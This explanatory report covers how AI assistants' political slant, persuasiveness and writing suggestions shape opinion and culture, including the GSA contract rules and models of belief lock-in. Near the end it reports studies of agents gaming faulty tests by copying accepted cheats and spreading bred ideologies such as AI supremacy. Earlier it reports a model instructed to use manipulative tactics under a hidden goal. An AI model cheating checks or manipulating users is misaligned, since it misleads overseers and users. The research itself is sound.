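The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, spent most of 2026 turning the principles into a contract clause. The law firm Jenner & Block notes that the March draft gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of forbidden dogma. The June draft dropped the example but listed ways a developer might introduce ideology, including training data, fine-tuning, retrieved sources and system prompts.

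The final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it omits the ban on partisan judgements and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. They must also report within seven days any significant change that makes the model more biased. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. This leaves officials with considerable power, because whoever designs such a test decides which statements count as ideology.

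Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that when a government builds its services on a commercial model, it takes on the values that the developer trained into it, and elected officials lose some authority to the company. The GSA has tried to prevent this with a contract clause that, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, overrides any conflicting vendor terms. But a contract can't remove a refusal that the developer built into the model in post-training. The government would have to get the developer to retrain the model, or buy a different one.

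ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026) reports that the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Claude during a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War over limits on the model's use.

China's rules apply to services for the general public, while the American clause covers only what the government buys. A vendor could satisfy the American clause with a special system prompt for federal customers, without changing the answers anyone else gets. If the vendor changed the model's post-training instead, all its users could get the version the government preferred.

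### Measuring a slant

Many researchers have measured models' politics with questionnaires such as the Political Compass Test, which asks people to agree or disagree with 62 statements and places respondents on a left-right and a libertarian-authoritarian scale. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger and colleagues (2024) found that most such studies force the model to pick one of the listed answers. Models gave substantially different answers when they could respond freely, and when the researchers rephrased a statement or changed how they forced the choice. People rarely ask an assistant to choose from a list of answers, so a forced answer may reveal little about what users see. It also can't capture bias in what a model emphasizes or omits.

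Waight and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's written answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, judging which answer was more favourable to China. The Chinese answers were substantially more favourable, and the pattern held for questions that real users had asked. They then examined 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. Commercial models portrayed governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

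This method measures the difference between two languages, so it can't show which answer is closer to the truth. The comparison of countries shows only a correlation, and people in different countries may write differently about their governments for reasons unrelated to state control. The training experiment with Llama 2 makes the explanation more convincing because the researchers changed the text themselves and saw the model's answers change.

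### What limits an owner's control

Developers often fail to get the behaviour they want from a model. In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users published historically inaccurate pictures, including some of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people and hadn't accounted for requests where that made no sense. xAI's changes to Grok in May and July 2025 also had effects far beyond any purpose the company admitted to. An instruction that works on one kind of question can produce nonsense on another, and a developer can't check every question in advance.

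Public exposure worked quickly in these cases because the answers were so strange. A subtler change would be much harder to find. Suppose a model favours each of two parties in half of its answers to evenly balanced questions, and its owner shifts this to 53% for one of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 4,300 answers from before the change and as many from after it. A shift to 70% would require only about 90 from each period. Collecting 4,300 answers is cheap for a research group, but no ordinary user would do it, and nobody could make the comparison afterwards without a record of the old answers. The known scandals therefore suggest that crude steering through a system prompt tends to be discovered, but they are poor evidence of how often companies steer their models.

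Current evidence for unintended slant is broader than the evidence for deliberate steering by private owners. State media affects models across companies and languages, while the clearest cases of political instructions from an owner's company all come from xAI. Unintended slant may also last longer, since someone has to notice it and change the training to remove it. But deliberate steering poses the greater risk of concentrated control, because an owner can aim it at a particular election or opponent and change it overnight.

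Users can leave a service whose answers they distrust, and the federal order against Claude shows that a large customer can leave over a model's restrictions. It is less clear whether ordinary users do leave. Grok's small share of website visits doesn't show whether the scandals drove people away, because its share was never close to ChatGPT's. Users also won't leave over a slant they haven't noticed.

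## How AI answers change opinions and narrow expression

A slant in an AI assistant's answers can affect what users believe and what they write, even if they don't notice it. Either effect can occur without the other. For example, many people can start writing alike without changing their opinions. The evidence for persuasion is stronger, because researchers have run very large experiments comparing people who talked to a persuasive AI system with similar people who didn't.

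### Conversations about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers recruited 76,977 UK adults, who rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. In each conversation, the model was instructed to argue for one side of one of 707 issues. The effect is the difference between these participants' average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

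The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, and the larger GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5. Talking to an earlier GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of that model's initial effect remained.

AI chatbots can shift people's opinions of presidential candidates, which are usually more settled than their views on a given policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AI persuasion before three national elections in a study published in *Nature* in December 2025. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that they recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election and randomly assigned each a chatbot supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political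 ads*, the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, although Cornell University's account, Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026), gives 1.5 points.

These shifts are small but larger than the usual effect of political advertising. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" (*AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*). Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opponents about 10 points. The largest shift came when about 500 people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Few of them would have heard much about psychedelics policy, whereas Americans had heard about Trump for nine years. People who knew less about politics were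 also easier to persuade. About a third of the effect lasted a month, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), a commentary published with the study.

A person can warm to a candidate by four points and still vote for the opponent. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. Rand said in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that about one in 25 Americans and about one in ten Canadians and Poles switched their stated vote.

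AI is more persuasive than even highly skilled people in written conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The researchers then showed 43 of the debaters what the AI would have said at each point in their own past conversations. The gap narrowed to 4.1 points after this training, and disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person.

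Debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. Any advantage from writing this much might shrink in spoken conversation, where nobody can take in 294 words at once. But the AI's advantage extends beyond changing opinions to raising money. In text chats, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

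### What makes AI persuasive

Post-training affects a model's persuasiveness more than size does. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power to train a model would add 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching the earlier version of GPT-4o.

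A campaign or a foreign government therefore doesn't need a leading developer's cooperation to build a persuasive chatbot, but it lacks the audience that OpenAI and Google already have.

Personal information about the user added only about 0.4 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring messages, and they found interactive messages no more persuasive than a generic one. The second result conflicts with the large advantage of conversation in the British experiments. The British sample was far larger, but the disagreement is a reason not to assume that conversation always persuades better than a static message.

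AI is most persuasive when it gives facts, or claims that sound like facts. Instructing it to give people information produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for instructing it simply to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories or appealing to the user's moral values worked less well. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts directly by stopping their chatbots from citing them, and the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

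The same instruction made the models less accurate. Across all the British conversations, fact-checking rated 81% of claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to provide information and 78% when it was given other instructions. A chatbot combining everything that raised persuasion would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Falsehoods don't seem to make a model more persuasive, since one explicitly told to make things up was no more convincing. Rand attributes the drop in accuracy to models running out of true facts when they are asked for more and more of them.

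In Lin and colleagues' study, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stay factual. So two campaigns could give the same model the same instructions and mislead voters to different degrees.

### Persuasion and manipulation

People who change their minds because they have learned something true have arguably gained agency. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reserves the word "manipulation" for influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. It also distinguishes how often a model tries manipulative tactics from how often people change their beliefs or behaviour.

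Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, or read cards with one-sided arguments. In one version, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave it the hidden goal without those instructions and told it not to deceive people. Afterwards, participants could back their opinion with money, for instance by giving part of their bonus to a campaign group. The groups, funds and supplements were invented, but participants learned this only later.

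In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when not. Both versions persuaded people more than the cards did, with no significant difference between them, so the tactics seem to have added little. In the other two subjects, instructions to manipulate increased the model's influence on some outcomes, making people surer of an investment strategy they already leaned towards and more likely to reverse their preference between supplements. On one health measure, the uninstructed model did worse than the cards. Results in India differed from those in the US and the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons, so the many findings from British and American participants may not hold for most of the world's users.

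Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way for a developer to judge how much a model influences people. The developer could remove every such phrase and still have a model that persuades just as well by presenting facts selectively.

### Suggestions while writing

An AI system can also influence people who never discuss the subject with it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue for one side, and could accept them word by word. The suggestions influenced both the posts and the writers' answers in a later survey. The researchers call this latent persuasion because the assistant makes one opinion easier to write down than another without trying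 to convince anybody.

A team including Mor Naaman, who co-wrote the 2023 study, repeated the experiment with more than 2,500 people and more divisive subjects, such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that writers moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a scale from 1 to 5. That is about an eighth of the scale, similar to the effect of a persuasive conversation in the British experiments, though the comparison is rough because the scales and questions differed. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning people that the AI could make mistakes did not prevent the shift.

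Interviews with writers suggest why this works. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) replayed 19 people's writing sessions to them and asked what they had been thinking at each moment. AI suggestions appeared about two seconds after a writer paused, often before the writer had finished coming up with ideas. The writer then began judging the suggestion instead of searching their own memory. In logs of 1,291 sessions, topics from the suggestions were more likely to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Writers felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

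All three studies used assistants with a strong, deliberate bias, so they show what someone could do with an assistant rather than what ordinary assistants do now. But the mechanism in *Reactive Writers* doesn't require a political motive, because any assistant that suggests a next sentence has to suggest one idea before another.

### Measuring similarity

Researchers usually compare texts by converting each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. To compare two lists *a* and *b*, they multiply them number by number, add up the results, and divide by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. The result, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), is called the cosine similarity. Identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score close to 0.

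*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, applied this method to 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, such as a request for a motto. Each model answered each request 50 times. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Someone who asks several assistants for ideas may therefore get less variety than they expect, for much the same reason that different models make the same mistakes on tests.

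These similarity scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good, varied answers to the same request would be. Jiang and colleagues gave a reference figure of 0.1 to 0.2, but it comes from answers to different requests, and two descriptions of phone cases will always resemble each other more than either resembles a poem. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so the models do repeat themselves, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

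The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the same request to 15 newer models 50 times each and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. They also calculated the effective number of comparisons, exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is each comparison's share. Ten equally common comparisons would score 10. Among answers that offered only one metaphor, the score was 1.86.

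This is very little variety, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. Neither study asked people to do the same task, and plenty of human writers would also compare time to a river, since the comparison is an old one. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that different prompts made the answers more varied, so users can get some of the missing variety by asking for it, though most probably won't.

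### Why better texts can mean less variety

Researchers can measure AI's effect on people's own writing without resolving this dispute, by comparing what people write with and without AI. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports such a comparison with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. The participants wrote in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and drafted an email asking their boss for leave. Some received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

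The suggestions made the Indian participants write more like the Americans. They wrote more about Western subjects, such as Western foods, and described their own food and festivals more as an outsider would. The assistant changed the Indians' writing more but sped up the Americans' writing more. The groups were small, with only 24 Indians writing unaided, and the experiment didn't test whether the changes in style lasted.

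AI assistance can improve each person's writing while making people's writing more alike. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their political opinions, then edited AI versions until they reflected their views. About 10,000 other people rated both versions without knowing which was which. They rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative on a 100-point scale, but also more alike on 22 of 29 characteristics.

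The AI changed weak writing most. Writers who seemed unusually unconfident on their own gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who seemed very confident gained fewer than 3. If two people would have scored 30 and 80 on their own, gains of this size would shrink the gap between them from 50 points to about 34. Writers who want to sound confident would be right to accept the help, but none of them can see that readers are losing a way to tell them apart.

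The AI versions also made writers' opinions seem more extreme. Most writers said they didn't want this, but they still preferred the AI paragraph to their own 63% of the time and edited it only 23% of the time. Warning them about the distortions changed neither figure. Röttger and colleagues could reduce the exaggeration by selecting among the AI's drafts, but writers then liked the results less. A developer that fixed the problem might therefore lose users to one that hadn't. In another experiment, readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and found their arguments more persuasive, when the AI had distorted the writers' opinions more. People reading such text could come to think the public is more certain and more divided than it is.

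Some of this language may have entered speech. Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, transcribed about 280,000 academic talks on YouTube. Words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", became more common after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts written with ChatGPT's help, and a change in vocabulary is weak evidence about whether people's ideas have become more alike. Even so, later models will learn from whatever people now write and say.

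### From experiments to mass influence

The participants in these experiments were paid to discuss politics. In the British study, they could collect their fee after two exchanges but stayed for about seven, which suggests that they found the conversations interesting, though they might never have started one unpaid. The Americans in the election study knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues regard attention as perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion, because the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best are also the hardest to get people to have.

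The 2016 presidential election in Pennsylvania gives a sense of how many conversations a close result might require. Trump won the state by 44,292 votes out of about 6 million, so the result would have changed if just over 22,000 of his voters had switched sides. Suppose that:

- 3 million people intend to vote for the leading candidate, and some of them have one conversation with an AI system that favours the opponent;
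- one in 25 of those people switches, as in Rand's figure for the US;
- a third of the switches last until polling day, in line with how much of the measured change in attitude remained after a month;
- nobody switches in the other direction, and turnout stays the same.

If all 3 million of the leading candidate's voters had the conversation, 3,000,000 × 1/25 × 1/3 = 40,000 would end up switching. For 22,000 to switch, about 55% of them would need to have it. If the conversations took place just before the vote and none of the effect faded, about 18% would be enough.

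A campaign chatbot that people had to seek out would be unlikely to reach even 18% of the opponent's supporters. A widely used assistant could reach that many, but most of its conversations have nothing to do with elections, and only about a tenth of people use chatbots for news in a given week. Its owner would also take a large risk by making it argue as openly as the chatbots in the experiments. A subtler slant would be safer for the owner and could continue for months, but it would presumably persuade fewer people per conversation, and nobody has measured whether small effects add up over that time or wear off.

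The calculation also assumes that only one side uses AI. If both campaigns had equally persuasive chatbots, or if rival assistants had opposite slants, many of the effects would cancel out, as those of television advertising partly do. They wouldn't cancel out if all the leading assistants shared a slant, or in local votes and obscure ballot measures where nobody funds an opposing campaign. Voters also know least about these local and obscure contests, so the experiments suggest persuasion would work best there.

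Chatbots can use the same abilities to correct mistakes. In a third study that Waldron describes, their arguments reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. The arguments seem to have persuaded them, rather than any special trust in machines. Which effect is stronger in ordinary use depends on what developers train assistants to do and how accurate the answers are.

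Suspicion gives people some protection against AI persuasion. In the study *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics and was less convincing when they believed it was politically biased.

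## How beliefs and values could freeze or drift

Conversations with AI assistants, and text written with their help, can end up in the training data of later models, so an assistant that changes what people say may also change what future assistants learn. This loop could weaken people's influence over culture in two ways. Beliefs could freeze if people and AI systems kept confirming each other's views until new evidence hardly mattered. Culture could drift if AI systems took over making and spreading ideas, and ideas no longer had to be good for people to last. Freezing is more likely if AI systems follow their users closely, and drift is more likely if they come to depend on people less and less.

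### A model of lock-in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit account of freezing. Lock-in is a state in which one set of ideas becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge, while the alternatives shrink or vanish. A population could lock in a wrong answer to a question that has a right one.

In the model, one AI system and *N* − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each user takes a new measurement, with a random error unrelated to anyone else's. Each user's private estimate is the average of their own measurements. Their aggregate belief, which is what they actually think and tell the AI, combines that estimate with the AI's latest answer. The AI combines all the users' aggregate beliefs and broadcasts the result.

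Everyone weights information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance and represents confidence. The correct way to combine two independent estimates is to average them in proportion to their precisions, and the precision of the result is the sum of their precisions. The model adds two trust weights. The AI multiplies each user's stated precision by λ₁, and each user multiplies the AI's by λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and a weight of 0 means ignoring it.

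The users mistakenly treat the AI's answer as independent evidence. Suppose Ana's measurements suggest that the number is 12. She tells the AI, which moves its estimate slightly towards 12. When she next consults it, she sees that its estimate is closer to 12 and becomes more confident. But some of that shift came from Ana, so she has counted her own measurements twice. She then reports her inflated confidence to the AI, which passes it on to everybody else.

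Whether this double counting grows or fades depends on how much confidence returns to users after a round trip through the AI. If every user becomes one unit more confident for no reason, the AI adds up *N* − 1 reports, each multiplied by λ₁, and gains (*N* − 1)λ₁ units. Each user then adds λ₂ times that amount, or (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. The double counting grows if this number is greater than 1 and fades if it is less than 1.

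Qiu and colleagues derive the same threshold from the trust matrix, a table of how much each participant trusts each of the others. Its largest eigenvalue is the factor by which double-counted confidence eventually grows in each round. To find it, suppose the AI has precision *a*, every user has precision *b*, and one round of trust multiplies both by the same factor η:

(*N* − 1)λ₁*b* = η*a*  and  λ₂*a* = η*b*

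Substituting *a* = η*b*/λ₂ into the first equation gives η² = (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. The largest eigenvalue is therefore √((*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂), which exceeds 1 exactly when (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ does.

If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less, everyone's aggregate belief converges to the truth with probability 1. If it is greater than 1, the probability that anyone's does is zero. (The published theorem uses the symbol for the private estimate, which always converges to the truth, but the proof concerns the aggregate belief.)

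With 100 users and one AI, *N* = 101. If both trust weights are 0.08, a round trip returns 100 × 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64 of the original confidence, and the eigenvalue is 0.8. Each user's confidence settles at 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.8 times what their own measurements justify. This is reasonable because the AI's answer also contains the other 99 users' evidence.

If both weights are 0.12, a round trip returns 1.44 times the original confidence, and the eigenvalue is 1.2. Over 50 rounds, double-counted confidence grows about 9,000-fold (1.2⁵⁰) while each user's real evidence grows only 50-fold, so new measurements soon have almost no effect.

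### What the model assumes

The theorem proves that a locked-in belief will be wrong, but the error may be small. With weights of 0.12, the final belief is mostly an average of the measurements from the first dozen or so rounds. These measurements come from 100 people, so their errors largely cancel, and the final error is typically about 3% of the error in a single measurement.

Lock-in does serious damage when people's early errors are all in the same direction and only later evidence would correct them. Qiu and colleagues give geocentrism, the theory that the sun and planets circle the Earth, as one example of a false belief. Most astronomers believed it before telescopes. If a population had already locked in that belief, Galileo's observations would have come too late to change it.

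The threshold is also probably harder to pass than it looks. With a billion users, trust weights of just 0.00004 would be enough, because the AI becomes more confident with every additional user. If its developer instead gave all the users together a fixed weight *c*, then λ₁ would be *c*/(*N* − 1) and the threshold would become *c*λ₂ = 1, so the number of users wouldn't matter. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a large group less.

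Users in the model also never learn to distrust the AI, however often their own measurements contradict it. In an extension where trust can change slowly, lock-in happens only if trust stays high enough. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion, would work against lock-in. An AI that learns from computer-checked proofs or laboratory results can be corrected from outside the loop. Moral and political values have no equivalent source of correction. But the theorem concerns beliefs about a number with a true value, so it doesn't strictly apply to moral and political values, which have no such number. At most it suggests how people could become more certain of values they already hold.

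*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival model with a less drastic result. Each person receives one piece of evidence at the start, then repeatedly averages their belief with the beliefs of the people they listen to and an AI's answer. The AI retrains on a weighted average of everyone's beliefs. Averaging can't inflate confidence. People always reach a consensus, with or without the AI, and the paper studies whose evidence counts most in it.

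In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, an AI that retrains quickly amplifies the beliefs of groups whose members already mostly listen to one another. With such an AI, no choice of training weights reliably beats having no AI across different social networks, although some choices do if the AI retrains slowly. Several local systems, each trained on people who know about a particular subject, improve learning in every network they consider. Replacing these with one global system makes beliefs less accurate on at least one subject. Much of the danger in this model comes from a single system serving everyone, so the model is relevant to the concentration of AI use in a few companies' products.

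### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had 100 copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, play the users, and gave each a short opinion on a question from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. One question was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by staying on the US Supreme Court after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, every user consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that had learned its opinions from the group. The users then restated their own opinions.

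Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four questions, opinions ended up close together, near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, the average opinion rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds.

The instructions to the simulated users probably explain part of this result. They described the authority as an expert and required users to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words without calling the issue complex, so users could not stay in the middle. Copies of a single model may also share leanings that would make their opinions converge even without feedback. The simulation couldn't test whether locked-in users would ignore new evidence, because it didn't introduce any.

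To look for the effect among real people, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a public website over about a year. They used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation and arranged about 5.4 million of them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. For any two concepts, let |*T*ᵤᵥ| be the size of the smallest branch containing both, and |*T*| the size of the whole tree. The diversity of a set of messages is then

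1 − log(average of |*T*| / |*T*ᵤᵥ|) / log |*T*|

Completely unrelated concepts score 1 and identical ones score 0. The score would be 0.5 if every pair shared a branch of about 2,300 concepts.

The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. If the feedback loop is real, diversity should fall over time, and fall faster whenever a new version of the model arrives, because the new version has learned from more recent human text.

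| Test | Change in diversity |
|---|---|
| Overall trend, GPT-4 conversations | Fell |
| Overall trend, GPT-3.5 conversations | Rose |
| Trend after each of three version changes | Turned downward all three times |
| Heavy users after version changes, allowing for other factors | Fell, but not quite significantly (*p* = 0.07) |

The version changes are the best evidence for the loop, because most other influences on users would not shift abruptly on the same dates. But most of the alternative measures of diversity did not change significantly after the last GPT-3.5 update. Among heavy users, all six measures fell after version changes, but only two of the declines were significant.

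Even a clear fall in diversity would be weak evidence of lock-in. Someone can ask about fewer subjects without holding fewer or firmer opinions, and a new version of a chatbot might attract narrower kinds of work. The analysis can't show that a new version learned from its users, which the feedback loop requires. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They suggest that companies with their own chatbots run randomised experiments, which could distinguish between these explanations.

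### Why harmful ideas have needed human hosts

The argument for drift starts from how ideas have survived. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and works of art as variants that compete to be copied. Recipes and craft techniques spread because they help the people who adopt them. Other ideas spread by exploiting people's weaknesses or through coercion. Both kinds have always needed people to carry them. This has limited the damage harmful ideas can do, because communities badly weakened by them tended to lose out to rivals. The Shakers, for example, a Christian sect that forbids sex and marriage, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today.

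This limit is loose, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that harmful ideologies have often persisted, usually by giving their followers something in return. People also steer culture deliberately, through schools, criticism and decisions about what to publish.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken these limits as it takes over more cultural work. People have reasons to let this happen, since companion chatbots offer patience and affection that many can't easily get from other people, and AI can produce songs and stories cheaply and tailor them to each person. Once AI systems create, recommend and summarise most works, ideas that AI systems can easily understand and pass on will have an advantage, even if people would not have chosen them.

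AI could also speed the process up. It took years for the public to become wary of spam and online radicalisation. AI systems could generate and test new versions of a conspiracy theory much faster than people could learn to recognise them. An ideology that ruined its human followers could also outlast them, because AI systems could keep promoting it.

An AI system that kept writing Shaker sermons after the last Shaker had died would harm nobody. A destructive idea would cause harm only if living people adopted it or AI systems acted on it using money, machines or official authority. The worst outcomes in the cultural argument therefore depend on AI systems also having a large role in the economy or the state.

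Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, a persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, as an example of an idea suited to machines. Sydney was emotionally volatile, defensive about its identity and sometimes hostile. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about them, so descriptions of Sydney entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

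People did much of the spreading because they found Sydney funny or alarming. The episode is good evidence that a pattern of behaviour can pass between different companies' models through public text, but not that it could survive without human interest. Developers now usually adjust their public models to prevent Sydney-like behaviour, so they still have some control over which patterns last.

### Ideas and habits that spread among AI systems

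Ideas can also pass directly between AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as file editors and messages. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a shared programming project and gave one of them instructions to convert the others to an ideology. The researchers had developed these instructions by having a language model repeatedly alter them and keeping the versions that spread best.

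In one run, the seeded agent sent messages about whales to the other agents, which used Claude Haiku 4.5. They started a "cetacean acoustic preservation project" and recorded it in the notes they kept for later sessions. Harmful ideologies generally spread less well. Calls for AI supremacy persuaded agents using Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not those using GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune.

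Whatever the ideology, the most successful instructions tended to use the same language about consciousness, resonance and science fiction. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that selection among AI systems will favour whatever those systems readily pass on. However, the researchers had to breed the messages deliberately, and Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but limited for now.

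Bad habits can spread without any persuasive message. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which a total of about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems. One test for each problem was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code just to pass a test, and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified.

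Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw the rejected code still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

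Other results suggest the habit is easier to contain than these figures imply. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When one agent in a team cheated and its code carried no label, 61 of 80 agents copied it. That number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning, and to 2 after a second warning. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat, with 82% of agents still cheating after one warning.

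The habit of cheating also barely outlasted the conversation in which an agent learned it. When agents that had seen a cheat accepted were given a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents working on a second problem followed the rules.

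A habit would become part of a lasting machine culture only if later agents inherited it through a shared memory or through training, and Vaid leaves open whether they would. Cheating spread best when an automatic check rewarded it. People can fix a bad check once they notice it, so in these experiments they still had considerable power over which habits survived.

### Whether human demand would still govern culture

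One objection to the drift argument is that AI systems could produce most culture without controlling it, because people would still decide what to read, watch and pay for. Anyone who fell for a ruinous ideology or an addictive stream of videos would visibly do badly, and others, including the next generation, would copy people who did well instead. Companies that wanted an audience would have to make things people liked.

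Music streaming gives the objection some support. The French service Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days, according to Clubic's *Marre de la musique générée par IA ?* (2026). Yet those tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, faked to collect royalties. If that proportion still holds, genuine plays of AI tracks could be as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

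People who prefer human music care about more than how it sounds. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned, 80% wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music, and most would need them to know who made a song, since 97% couldn't tell two AI tracks from a human one.

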